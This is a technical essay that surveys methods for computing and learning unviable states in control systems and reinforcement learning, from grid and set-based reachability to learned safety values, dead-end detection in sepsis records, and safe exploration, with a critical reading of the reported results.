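The standard way to solve the equation is to store the safety value at every point of a grid and update each value from its neighbours until the values stop changing. With 100 points per dimension, the car's two dimensions need 10,000 points. Three dimensions need a million, and six need 10¹². At four bytes per value, the six-dimensional grid takes four terabytes. Halving the spacing multiplies this by 64. A drone's state, made up of its position, its orientation and the rates at which both change, has twelve dimensions and would need 10²⁴ points.

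According to Ganai and colleagues, people have applied the grid approach in practice to systems with at most six dimensions. Heim and Spröwitz report that, as of 2018, more specialised methods, which compute inner or outer approximations for particular classes of systems, could handle six to ten dimensions. Going beyond that requires a trade-off.

Decomposition splits the system into parts with fewer dimensions and solves each on its own grid. For example, a drone that accelerates independently in the east–west and north–south directions has four state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a full grid has 10⁸ points, while two separate grids have 20,000 points between them. However, the split can lose information about timing. Suppose the drone is flying east and north at 10 m/s each and can slow down at 2 m/s² in each direction, so that it needs 25 m to stop. A square pillar, 1 m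 wide, begins 2 m further east and 20 m further north. The drone cannot avoid crossing both the pillar's east–west range and its north–south range, but it can cross the first after about 0.2 seconds and the second after about 2 seconds, so it never hits the pillar. A program that counts a state as unviable whenever both parts are unviable will wrongly include this one.

Some systems can be split without this error. Other shortcuts rely on special properties of the dynamics. Ganai and colleagues mention convexity and order-preserving dynamics, in which a system that starts ahead of another stays ahead.

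Set-based methods apply the dynamics to whole regions of states, such as boxes or polytopes. In *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014) find inevitable collision states by growing the obstacles in the state space in this way. They tested an algorithm for static environments in simulation, and report that it handles several obstacles and various high-dimensional systems, including a car-like one. Unlike earlier checkers, it does not rely on a sample of manoeuvres, which may leave out the one that avoids collision. However, set-based methods lose accuracy in the shape of the regions. After one step, a box of states has usually become curved or slanted, so the program encloses it in a larger box, and the excess can build up from step to step.

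A neural solver trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at sampled states. It stores the network's parameters instead of a value for every grid point, so its memory use need not grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But it gives up the guarantee of correctness, because the network may fit the equation well at the sampled states and still get the sign of the safety value, which separates viable from unviable states, wrong elsewhere. Learning the safety value from an agent's own experience adds another source of error, because the dynamics are then unknown.

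### Over-estimates and under-estimates

Whether an error does harm depends on how the result is used. Suppose the car needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s, but a program computes 30 m. A driver who always keeps that distance will never hit the wall, but the program wrongly counts a car at 27 m as lost. If the program instead computes 22 m, every car it counts as lost really is lost, but a driver who relies on it may be at 24 m and think the car can still stop.

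To avoid failure, one needs an over-estimate of the unviable set, while proving that failure is inevitable requires an under-estimate. The terms "inner" and "outer" usually refer to estimates of the viability kernel, not the unviable set. An inner estimate lies within the kernel, so every state in it is viable, and its complement over-estimates the unviable set. An outer estimate contains the kernel, so every state outside it is unviable, and its complement under-estimates the unviable set.

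Most tools compute inner estimates of the safe set, because their users want to keep a system safe. For example, Tabbara and colleagues note that ROCS 2.0, a program for designing controllers with guarantees, proves that a controller can meet the specification from some states, but generally proves nothing about the rest. A state outside a certified safe set may be unviable, or the program may have failed to find a proof that the state is safe.

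The set of actions matters in the same way. A program that considers only three steering angles may miss a fourth that would save the car, and so wrongly label the state unviable. This error is harmless in a safety filter, which becomes a little too strict, but it would invalidate a proof that failure is inevitable.

### Bounds from both sides

Tabbara and colleagues compute both estimates at once for systems that move in discrete steps. They divide the state space into cells. For every cell and action, they simulate one step from the centre of the cell and draw a box around the result. They use a known limit on how fast nearby states can move apart to make the box large enough to contain the next state from anywhere in the cell.

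They then compute two numbers for every cell s, where s′ runs over the cells that the box touches:

lower(s) = min{ lowest l in s, max over actions of min over s′ of lower(s′) }

upper(s) = min{ highest l in s, max over actions of max over s′ of upper(s′) }

The lower number is computed as if the system always lands in the worst of the possible cells. If it is positive, every state in the cell is viable. The upper number is computed as if the system always lands in the best one. If it is zero or negative, every state in the cell is unviable. Zero counts as unviable because failure is defined here as l ≤ 0.

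Some cells satisfy neither condition. For the car, one such cell covers distances from 24 to 26 m and speeds from 19 to 21 m/s. The car needs about 22.6 m to stop from 19 m/s and about 27.6 m from 21 m/s, so the cell contains some states from which it can stop in time and others from which it can't. The algorithm splits such cells in two and computes the bounds again.

If the upper bound first drops to zero or below in round k, every sequence of actions leads to failure within k steps. This time limit is the continuous counterpart of the round number in the finite procedure.

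One of the test systems is a Dubins car, a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. It must stay inside a square and avoid a disc in the middle. With steps of 0.3 s, three steering actions and a grid of 1,728,000 cells, the method proves that 56% of the cells are viable and 27% are unviable, leaving about 17% undecided. As a check, Tabbara and colleagues simulated every possible action sequence from nine states in each of the 464,032 cells proven unviable, and every run failed within the predicted time.

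The results for the other four systems are for a harder task, reaching a target without failing on the way. Here "lost" means that no policy reaches the target safely, so a lost state can still be viable.

| System | Dimensions | Actions | Share of state space decided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | None | 97.7% | 292 s |
| Aircraft evading a pursuer | 3 | 5 | 88.0% | 1,301 s |
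| Point mass moving in a plane | 4 | 9 | 94.3% | 1,910 s |
| Bicycle model of a car | 5 | 9 | 11.5% | 64 s |

The bicycle model's computation time is short only because the run had to stop early, when the next refinement needed more than the laptop's 18 GB of memory. The method removes the uncertainty about the direction of a grid's errors, but the computation it requires still grows exponentially.

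The proofs that a state is lost hold only for the finite sets of actions used in the tests. If the real vehicle can also steer at angles in between, it may be able to escape from a state that the method proves lost. Tabbara and colleagues prove that larger boxes can cover these intermediate actions too, provided that similar actions have similar effects, but they do not use this extension in their experiments. The tests also compute each step by numerical integration. A strict guarantee for the original equations of motion would require bounding the integration error as well, and suitable solvers exist for this.

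### Using a proven losing set to repair a controller

Kresse and colleagues use an under-estimate of the unviable set to find small changes that make a trained controller pass a safety check it has failed. Blocking the last action before the failure may be useless, because the critical action may have come many steps earlier. Their method, ReachECO, therefore searches for a safe alternative at the step where the check failed, and moves back one step at a time if it finds none.

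During this search, the method builds a set of states that it has proven lost, which may at first contain only the unsafe states. It can add a box of states if, for every action in a finite list, all the boxes that could follow lie entirely within the set. These following boxes are larger than the regions the system can actually reach, so the requirement is stricter than necessary and the set remains an under-estimate. When the method looks for a safe action, it rejects any action whose following box touches the set at all.

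Over-estimating the set of unviable states would also produce safe controllers here, but it might rule out repairs that work. An under-estimate lets the search skip unviable states without discarding any state that the listed actions can save.

The first test system is adaptive cruise control, in which a car must not run into a vehicle ahead that drives at constant speed. This is the same problem as the car in front of the wall, with distance and speed measured relative to the vehicle ahead, so the formula v²/(2a) gives the true losing set. The model's maximum deceleration of 100 m/s² is far beyond any ordinary car's. For starting distances of up to 30 m, repair and verification took 163 seconds on average when the method did not add to its losing set, and 29 seconds when it did. The average fell to 11 seconds when the method started from a losing set computed in advance, and to 3 seconds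 when it was given the exact set. The method repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for all time.

For starting distances of up to 100 m, Kresse and colleagues gave the method only one alternative action, full braking. Allowing only one alternative would in general make the losing set far too large, but in this system a collision that full braking can't prevent is unavoidable. The choice of actions would matter more in their second test, where a car must steer around two obstacles. There the repair was limited to eight changes to the steering, so a state proven lost under those eight might still be escapable by steering at some other angle or by braking.

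The original controller for that car had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but the safety check found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed the controller in 39 small regions of the state space and proved it safe after 42 seconds. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the changes removed rare real failures or only cases that looked dangerous because the boxes were too large. In the third test, a docking task, the method certified all three controllers, one of them unchanged, in between 15 minutes and just over an hour.

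These systems are small, and Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional dynamics as the main remaining challenge. But even a partial losing set can be useful. In the cruise-control results, it cut the repair time by more than 80%.

### What no algorithm can decide

For finite systems, trimming always finds every unviable state. No algorithm can do this for all continuous systems, even with unlimited time and memory. The mathematician Vincent Blondel and colleagues proved this for piecewise-affine systems, which divide the state space into regions and, in each region, multiply the state by a fixed matrix and add a constant. They considered the mortality problem, which is to decide whether every trajectory eventually reaches the origin. If reaching the origin counts as failure, this means deciding whether every state is unviable. The problem is undecidable in two or more dimensions, meaning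 that no algorithm answers it correctly for every such system. Whether the trajectory from a given state ever reaches a given region is also undecidable.

The difficulty arises because a piecewise-affine system can simulate a computer, even though these systems have no controls and therefore no policies to compare. Two numbers can store a memory tape in their digits, and multiplying or dividing them shifts the tape left or right. If entering the failure set represents the program stopping, predicting failure means predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in general.

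The result rules out a program that takes any piecewise-affine system and always returns a complete and correct map of its unviable states. Any program that attempts this must sometimes leave states undecided, run forever or make mistakes. The result does not make any particular state unknowable. The stopping distance determines whether each state of the car is viable, and the methods above do the same for most states of several nonlinear systems. The imitation of a computer also depends on unlimited precision in the digits, which no physical vehicle has.

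Suppose that time runs in steps, the agent has finitely many actions, and a program can compute each step exactly. If a state is unviable, every action sequence fails within some fixed number of steps, so a program that tries all sequences of increasing length will eventually prove that the state is unviable. The search can be long, since three actions and 20 steps already give about 3.5 billion sequences, but it is sure to end. If the state is viable, the same search never ends. Proving viability takes a further argument, such as a set that passes Nagumo's test, and no method finds such an argument in every case. If a search has tried all sequences of up to a million steps without proving failure, it therefore shows only that the agent can last at least that long.

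## Can unviable states be learned from experience, and at what cost?

Computing unviable states requires a model of what each action does. An agent without a model can still try actions and observe the results. After enough failures, it can learn to recognise unviable states well before failure occurs. But if failure is final, the agent may not survive long enough to learn this.

### Learning the safety value

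When time runs in steps, the safety value satisfies

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over actions of V(s′) }

where l(s) is the signed distance from state s to the failure set and s′ is the next state. The smallest distance from now on is either the present one or the smallest one still to come.

An agent can learn from this equation without knowing the dynamics. It takes an action, observes the next state, and moves its estimate for the starting state and action slightly towards the value on the right-hand side. Over many trials, the effect of a crash spreads backwards to the estimates for the states that lead to it.

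The equation can have many solutions. In the spaceship example, suppose the distances to failure in states 3, 4 and 5 are 2, 1 and −1. The ship can hover in state 3 forever, so the true safety value there is 2. But because hovering leads back to state 3, the equation defines V(3) largely in terms of itself, and any number from −1 to 2 satisfies it. If a learning error puts the estimate at −0.5, the agent will classify the state as unviable, and more hovering will not correct the error.

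Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solve this problem with a discount factor γ:

V(s) = (1−γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over actions of V(s′) }

*λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. In the spaceship example with γ = 0.9, a full update changes the mistaken estimate of −0.5 to 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.25. The next two updates give −0.025 and about 0.18, and the estimate then climbs towards 2, which is now the only solution.

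The same happens from any starting guess. Suppose two guesses differ by at most D in every state. Taking the best action cannot make them differ by more than D, and neither can taking the minimum with the same l(s). Multiplying by γ then reduces the difference to at most γD. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) explains that repeating such an update, called a contraction, always leads to the same solution. With γ = 0.99, 459 full updates reduce any error to at most 1% of its original size. With γ = 0.999, it takes about 4,600.

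Fisac and colleagues used Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each state-action pair, and compared the results with analytic and numerical solutions. They also learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions, three times as many as grids can handle in practice. For systems that large, there is no grid solution to check the learned boundary against.

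### How discounting moves the boundary

A discount makes late failures count for less, so an unviable state can look viable if failure is far enough off. Consider a plane that has entered the cave and can fly on for k more steps, always 10 m from the nearest wall, before an unavoidable crash. Let l be −1 m after the crash. Its true safety value is −1 m throughout, but working backwards from the crash, the discounted equation gives

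V = 10 − 11γᵏ

With γ = 0.99, this value is negative only during the last nine steps before the crash. A hundred steps before the crash, it is about 6 m, which looks safe. With γ = 0.999, it becomes negative 95 steps before the crash.

The discounted value also depends on how the designer measures distance inside the failure set. If l were −10 m after the crash, the value with γ = 0.99 would be negative for the last 68 steps instead of the last nine. Without discounting, this choice would not affect the value's sign.

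For deterministic dynamics, the exact solution of the discounted equation is never below the true safety value, because the equation mixes the smallest distance with the present distance, which is never smaller. A negative value therefore proves that a state is unviable, but a positive value does not prove that it is viable, which is what a safety filter must establish. A neural network that approximates the solution can err in either direction.

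The error has a different direction when the agent also has to reach a target. According to *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a similar discount then gives a cautious set, one inside the true set. Success can come late in that task, and the discount makes late success count for less.

As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted safety value, but learning becomes slower. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) instead limits the number of steps, so it can work backwards from the last step and needs no discount to converge. However, it does not detect failures that would occur just after the last step.

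The simpler discount shrinks the value of every viable state to zero, but this one preserves some margins. For example, a system that can stay 10 m from failure for ever, and never gets further away, has a value of exactly 10 m.

### Learning the probability of a bad ending

The safety value requires a measure of distance to failure. Many problems have no such measure, and one can observe only whether a run ended well or badly. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) shows how to learn from such outcomes. It builds on a 2019 paper by Fatemi and other co-authors, which introduced the approach for agents that explore by trial and error.

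The agent receives a reward of −1 when a run ends badly and 0 at every other step. Rewards are not discounted, so the expected total reward of a run is the negative of the probability that it ends badly. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected total reward the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s. Then −Q(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of a bad ending after that action.

In a dead-end, a bad ending has probability 1 whatever the agent does, so −Q equals 1 for every action. No other state has this property.

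Q must be learned without a discount. The damaged drone over the sea has a 1% chance of crashing each minute and cannot land, so it is in a dead-end. With a discount of 0.99 per minute, −Q would be only about 0.5, the same as for a drone with an even chance of crashing at once. But without a discount, the update is no longer a contraction, so the method relies on runs ending. Fatemi and colleagues require every state to have some chance of reaching an ending.

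### How often an agent may take a risky action

Fatemi and colleagues use Q to limit how often a policy may choose each action. If an action has a probability of at least λ of leading directly to a dead-end or a bad ending, they want the policy to choose it with probability at most 1−λ. For example, if an action has an 80% chance of such a result, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time.

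Checking this directly would require knowing all the dead-ends. But −Q is the sum of three probabilities:

−Q(s, a) = P(dead-end next) + P(bad ending next) + P(bad ending later, despite the best actions)

The last term covers bad luck after the agent has reached a state that is not a dead-end. It cannot be negative, so −Q is at least as large as the sum of the other two, which is at least λ. Hence 1+Q ≤ 1−λ, and it is enough to require

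π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. This one rule covers every value of λ, and it uses only numbers that the agent can learn.

Suppose the damaged drone is hovering over rough ground near the coast. As before, it has a 10% chance of crashing if it lands and a 1% chance if it hovers for another minute, after which it can still land. It could also take a shortcut across a bay, with a 70% chance that the wind carries it out to sea permanently and a 30% chance that it comes back over land. Or it could fly straight out to sea.

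| Action | Dead-end or crash next | Crash later, despite the best actions | −Q | Highest allowed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Hover for a minute | 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.109 | 0.891 |
| Cross the bay | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Fly out to sea | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rule forbids flying out to sea but otherwise restricts the drone little. A drone that hovers with probability 0.891 each minute and otherwise lands obeys the rule, yet it has about a 17% chance of crashing, compared with 10% if it lands at once. The rule limits the risk of each choice separately, and small risks can add up over a run.

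Sometimes no policy can satisfy the theorem's condition, which limits the probability of choosing an action to one minus its risk. If a state has only two actions and each has a 60% risk, the policy may choose each at most 40% of the time, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%. In a dead-end, the limit is zero for every action. The theorem remains true in such states, but it does not help the agent choose an action.

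### Telling a dead-end from a very bad state

Fatemi and colleagues prove that, in a finite model, some threshold above −1 separates the Q-values of actions that are certain to lead to a dead-end or a bad ending from those of all other actions. But the gap between the two groups can be tiny. If an action offers a one-in-a-million chance of rescue, its Q-value is −0.999999, and a learning error much smaller than 1% would hide the difference.

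In practice, they therefore set the threshold by hand. They illustrate this with Life-Gate, a small navigation task in which the agent must find a "life gate" and avoid "death gates". Once the agent enters the dead-end region, its choices no longer matter, though it may wander for a random number of steps before it reaches a death gate. When the values were more than 90% trained, a threshold of −0.7 separated most of the dead-ends from other states. However, a state with a 25% chance of rescue would also count as a dead-end at that threshold.

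A second network, trained with a reward of +1 for a good ending and 0 otherwise, serves as a check on the first. If every run ends either well or badly, the highest achievable probability of a good ending is 1+Q, where Q is the value the first network estimates, so the second network would be redundant if the estimates were perfect. Because they are imperfect, a state counts as a dead-end only if both networks agree. Deep reinforcement learning also tends to overestimate values, which makes the network trained on bad endings raise fewer false alarms but miss more dead-ends.

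### Counting the actions that are left

An agent can also learn Heim and colleagues' safety measure, which is the number of viable actions available in a state. For continuous actions, they use the size of the set of viable actions.

After each trial, the agent records a number for the state and action it tried. The number is zero if the system failed, and otherwise the agent's current estimate of how many viable actions the next state has. Once the spaceship's agent has learned that every action from state 4 leads to a crash, any action that leads to state 4 also gets a zero. This is the trimming procedure for known systems, except that the agent discovers the transitions by trying actions.

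The estimates must start out too high. If the agent initially believed that hovering in state 3 was unviable, it would count no viable actions there. Trying to hover would then return it to a state with an estimate of zero, which would seem to confirm the belief. Optimistic estimates prevent this error, but they also make the agent more likely to try actions that end in a crash.

Heim and colleagues compromise by using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates values for untried state-action pairs from similar ones and gives the uncertainty of each estimate. They use an optimistic estimate to count viable actions and a cautious one to choose what to try. Among the actions that the cautious estimate allows, the agent tries the one it is least certain about. If none qualifies, it takes the one most likely to be safe. The method is no longer guaranteed to find the true viable set,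 but they report that in practice it reduces failures and finds a cautious subset. After a failure the algorithm restarts the system in another state, so it suits systems whose failures are harmful but not final.

Counting a state's viable actions can overstate its safety, because the count ignores how many viable actions will be available afterwards. Suppose state A has three viable actions, but all three lead to state B, which has only one. Heim and colleagues write that an agent above a chosen safety level can stay above it indefinitely, but an agent in A must drop from three viable actions to one. The count also depends on how the designer lists the actions, since splitting one steering command into ten nearly identical ones makes a state look safer without making it any safer.

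### Entropy and the number of viable actions

Entropy regularisation, a common technique in reinforcement learning, takes later choices into account without counting them explicitly. It rewards an agent for keeping its choice of action random by adding α times the policy's entropy to the reward at each step, where α is called the temperature. A policy that chooses among n actions with equal probability has entropy ln n, the highest possible for n actions.

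If an agent must avoid critical actions, its entropy in a viable state can be at most the logarithm of the number of viable actions. The limit is about 1.39 with four viable actions, 1.10 with three, and zero with one. An agent that wants high entropy over time therefore has a reason to avoid states with few viable actions, and states that would soon force it into one. *Viability of Future Actions* argues that this makes the agent's behaviour more robust, because a disturbance is less likely to push it into a critical action.

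*Viability of Future Actions* uses a counterexample to show why the policy's own entropy is a better measure than a simple count of viable actions. One of two routes passes through a state with an extra viable action, but that action leads to a place with few choices. The count treats the extra action as an advantage and rates the routes as equal. With entropy, the agent benefits from the extra action only if it sometimes takes it, and then it also faces the limited choices that follow.

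The agent does not know at first which actions are viable, so in practice it receives a penalty for failure instead of being restricted to viable actions. Entropy regularisation gives every action a positive probability, including critical ones, so the resulting stochastic policy is never completely safe. If the penalty is large enough, however, always taking that policy's most probable action is safe.

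In a small grid world, an agent had to walk from the bottom-left corner to a target on the right side, past a cliff in the bottom row. At higher temperatures it kept further from the cliff and took longer. When it was rewarded only for entropy, it preferred the top-left corner to walking past the cliff to the target.

The other experiments trained agents without noise and then added random disturbances to their actions. In one, the agent had to lean a pendulum towards an angle of 40°, from which its motor was too weak to recover, without letting it fall to 90°. In the other, the agent controlled the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must stay upright. Each temperature had 25 training runs, each tested on 100 episodes. The table gives the average share of episodes without failure. The pendulum's actions range from −2 to 2 and the hopper's from −1 to 1.

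| Temperature | Pendulum, noise up to 1.0 | Pendulum, noise up to 1.6 | Hopper, noise up to 0.5 | Hopper, noise up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 83% | 48% |

For the pendulum, the effect is large and fairly consistent. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept it closer to upright, which lowered their reward but left room for mistakes. The hopper's results varied much more between training runs, and some hoppers learned to stay safe by standing still instead of performing the task. At a temperature of 1.0, the hopper avoided failure in only 89% of episodes even without noise, so more entropy does not always help.

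The evidence linking entropy to robustness is limited to these experiments and an informal argument, and *Viability of Future Actions* leaves a proof to future work. The penalty must also grow with the temperature. In one version of the cliff task, an agent that falls is trapped but keeps collecting entropy, so at a high enough temperature any fixed penalty becomes too small to matter.

### Why an agent cannot learn everything safely

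All these methods get their information about failure from failures. If failures are final and the agent knows nothing beforehand, it cannot find out which actions are critical without risking a failure.

Suppose an agent controls a machine with a red button and a blue button. One button destroys the machine and the other is harmless, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It can also wait, which it knows is safe, but it learns nothing about the buttons by waiting. The only way to find out which one is dangerous is to press one and risk destroying the machine.

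Choosing at random does not help. If the agent eventually presses a button, at least one of the two must have a probability of ½ or more of being pressed first, and that may be the dangerous one. The risk grows with the number of untried actions. If each of 50 untried actions independently has a 2% chance of being critical, an agent that tries them all has only about a 36% chance of surviving.

Surviving an action does not prove that it was safe, either. The plane that enters the cave can fly on for a long time before it crashes, so its pilot may record the turn into the cave as a success. When outcomes depend on chance, an agent may also have been lucky. It takes 299 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that an action's risk of failure is below 1%.

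If somebody can reset the system after a failure, the agent can learn from its failures, and what matters is how many it needs. Even then, random exploration is not always the fastest way to learn. Heim and colleagues cite Moldovan and Abbeel's result that more cautious exploration can often lead to faster convergence. This is plausible because an agent that gets stuck early sees little of its environment.

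An agent also does not need to learn everything about the unviable states. In 2021, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe examined what an agent must explore to learn safety constraints. To stay safe, it only has to rule out the critical actions, which lead from a viable state to an unviable one. A driver must know at what distance to start braking, but does not need to know how different ways of braking would turn out from 5 m away. The agent therefore has less to learn, but it must still learn about the dangerous actions.

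### Ways round the problem

The argument assumes that the agent has no information except its own experience. Each way round it adds some from elsewhere.

An agent that already knows roughly how a system behaves can start with a large safety margin and reduce it as it learns. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, by Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, does this by combining approximate knowledge of the system with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. According to Heim and colleagues, the method learns a model of the dynamics and disturbances, computes a cautious safe set, and usually expands the set as it collects data. Fisac's group demonstrated it on a quadcopter.

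The guarantee can fail if the model is wrong. Suppose a driver assumes that the car can brake at 6 m/s² or more. At 20 m/s, 34 m is then enough room to test the brakes for the first time. If the test shows that the car can brake at 8 m/s², the driver can reduce the distance to 25 m. But if the road is icy and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop, so a first test with 34 m of room ends in a crash.

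**Smoothness assumptions.** An agent may be able to infer that an untried state is safe because it is close to one it has tested. Suppose a rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, measures a slope of 20° where it stands, and knows that the slope changes by at most 5° per metre. All the ground within 2 m is then safe. The rover can take new measurements from within this area to extend it.

This works only if the agent can measure something that gives warning before danger. Heim and colleagues note that people usually choose this quantity by hand, that it only indicates what might cause failure, and that they often make it more cautious than necessary. A driver can measure the distance to a wall, but that distance changes smoothly even as the car passes the point where it can no longer stop. The safety value would give warning, but that is what the agent was trying to learn. The assumption that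 a warning exists may also be false, for example at the edge of a cliff.

An agent can learn from others' recorded failures. Fatemi and colleagues do this with hospital records of patients with sepsis, where experimenting to find out which treatments kill would be unethical. They argue that such data can show which treatments to avoid even when it isn't enough to determine the best one.

It is harder to show from records that a state is a dead-end. If nobody tried the treatment that would have saved a patient, the patient's state may look like a dead-end in the data even though it was not. The records may also contain nothing about the critical action the agent is about to take.

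An agent can learn from as many failures as it needs in simulation, because a simulated robot can fall without damage. But the lessons carry over to the real world only if the simulator is accurate near the boundary of the viability kernel. If a car's simulated brakes are slightly stronger than the real ones, the agent will learn to brake slightly too late. Checking the simulator near that boundary may require the dangerous experiments that the simulation was supposed to avoid.

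**Asking for help.** In the example with the two buttons, asking one question of somebody who knows the machine would be enough. Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell studied agents that can make irreparable mistakes but can ask a mentor what to do. They show that in general, an agent must either keep asking at a rate that does not fall or face near-certain catastrophe in the long run. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and the agent can apply what it learns to similar situations, it can ask less and less often while its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

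The agent still has to ask before it takes the critical action, so it must notice when a situation is unfamiliar. The mentor also has to know the answer, so somebody must have learned it in one of the other ways.

### Counting the failures during training

Eisele and colleagues' method, Dyna-SAuR, combines initial data with a simulator that the agent learns. It trains seven neural networks to predict the next state and treats predictions as unreliable where the networks disagree. It then trains a safety filter entirely in simulation, counting both crashes and entry into unreliable regions as failures. The filter replaces any action it classifies as unviable with the closest one it classifies as viable.

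The agent then learns its task in the real environment with this filter in place. (In the experiments, the "real" environment is a simulator, but the method has no access to its equations.) The new data make the networks reliable in a larger region, so the next filter can be less strict, and the agent gradually moves into areas that the initial data did not cover.

Training the filter well requires experience in states where failure is close but still avoidable. Finding the last such moment exactly is infeasible for most systems, so Eisele and colleagues take states from a fixed range before each simulated failure, hoping that many of them are still viable. The range is 10 to 50 steps before failure for one task and 20 to 100 for the other.

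In the first task, a cart balances a pole and must reach a goal close to the end of its track. In the second, a two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six action variables must not fall over or jump too high. The height limit requires planning ahead, because once the walker is in the air, it can't stop itself from rising above the limit.

Each method had ten training runs per task. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run with the cart. In both tasks, it had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of the three methods it was compared with. One of these methods, which had no safety mechanism, performed both tasks better than Dyna-SAuR. With the walker, Dyna-SAuR's performance stopped improving, and Eisele and colleagues see exploration in systems with many dimensions as a limitation.

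These figures leave out any failures during the initial data collection, so they do not give the total number of failures needed to learn the task. A controller that could already balance the cart, or a partly trained walker, collected the initial data without safety constraints, and every second action was random. This took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker, the same number as in 100 of the method's later rounds of data collection. The comparison with other methods is still reasonably fair, because they received the same data or took the same number of steps before the count began. Eisele and colleagues justify the initial data by saying that safety without any prior knowledge is an ill-defined problem, and that recorded data from any other policy could be used instead. Any early failures would then have occurred while that policy was running.

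## How well have such states been recognised in practice?

In a small simulation, a program can list the unviable states and compare them with the states a method has flagged. No such list exists for a hospital ward or a road junction, so researchers can only observe whether the patient died or the vehicles collided. They can infer less about unviable states from these outcomes than it might seem.

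### Dead-ends in intensive care

Fatemi and colleagues applied their dead-end method to the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All were treated at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, and 1,881 died. The records cover up to 72 hours per patient in four-hour steps. Fatemi and colleagues classified the doctors' choice at each step as one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

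One neural network condensed each patient's history into a state. A second estimated the lowest achievable risk of death after each treatment, as a value between −1 and 0, and a third estimated the highest achievable chance of recovery. The held-out test set contained 2,660 patients who survived and 282 who died.

The method raised a red flag for a treatment if the second network's value was −0.25 or lower and the third's was 0.75 or lower. It flagged a patient's state as a dead-end if the median values over all 25 treatments met the same thresholds. The table gives the share of test patients with a red flag at various times before the end of their records.

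| Hours before the end | Treatment flagged: non-survivors | Treatment flagged: survivors | State flagged: non-survivors | State flagged: survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

Fatemi and colleagues conclude from these figures that some real patients reach dead-ends, and that about 12% of the treatments given to dying patients reduced their chances of survival.

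The flags do help predict who will die. The percentages for 24 hours before the end fit 246 non-survivors, of whom 26 would have been in a flagged state. The 0.1% of survivors in a flagged state amounts to at most three people. About nine in ten of the patients with a flagged state therefore died.

However, the earliest warnings are based on very few patients. The percentages for 48 hours before the end are consistent with a group of 185 non-survivors, and 2.7% of that group is five people. Four hours before the end, 78% of the non-survivors were still in unflagged states. The method may have missed them, or doctors may still have been able to save them, and the records are not enough to determine which.

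### What a red flag means

In theory, a dead-end has a value of exactly −1. Taken literally, a value of −0.25 means the best care would save three out of four patients. The network's values are probably not accurate probabilities, since far more than a quarter of the patients with flagged states died, and the training procedure deliberately over-represented the last step before death. But a 90% death rate under the care patients received does not show that death was certain under the best possible care.

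Using the median weakens the claim further. A state is a dead-end only if even the best treatment fails, whereas a low median shows only that about half of the treatments look bad. Fatemi and colleagues sensibly chose the median because the highest of 25 estimates may be high only through error, particularly for treatments that doctors rarely gave.

The 25 treatments are also only a small part of what doctors can do, and they leave out antibiotics, surgery and mechanical ventilation. Even a perfect result would show only that no combination of fluids and vasopressors could save a patient who otherwise received the usual care.

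The study also defines "death" unusually, as the last recorded point at which a non-surviving patient's death was imminent, which may be hours or days before biological death. This includes cases in which staff disconnected life support or a patient asked for treatment to stop. If doctors stop treatment because they believe that a patient cannot recover, the patient dies, and the method learns that such states lead to death, whether or not the doctors were right.

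Fatemi and colleagues say that clinicians' notes confirm that dead-ends exist. In the case they describe in most detail, the notes record a patient's worsening condition and the family's discussions about withdrawing life support. The notes are good evidence that the people at the bedside expected the patient to die, but they can't show that every other treatment would have failed.

The results may look better than they would in other patients, because Fatemi and colleagues chose the thresholds from histograms that, according to the caption, show the test data. A threshold chosen to separate survivors from non-survivors in one group of patients will usually do somewhat worse in another. Fatemi and colleagues did not test the method on patients from a second hospital or ask clinicians to assess the treatments it advised against. A review table in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety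 of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) lists the study as evaluated on past records only.

The paper itself is more careful towards its end, where it warns readers not to interpret red flags as exact mathematical dead-ends.

### Did the treatments do harm?

A flagged treatment is not necessarily harmful. If a patient has a 30% risk of death whatever the doctors do, an accurate network gives every treatment a value of −0.3, and the method flags all of them. To show that a treatment reduced the patient's chances, one has to show that another would have been better.

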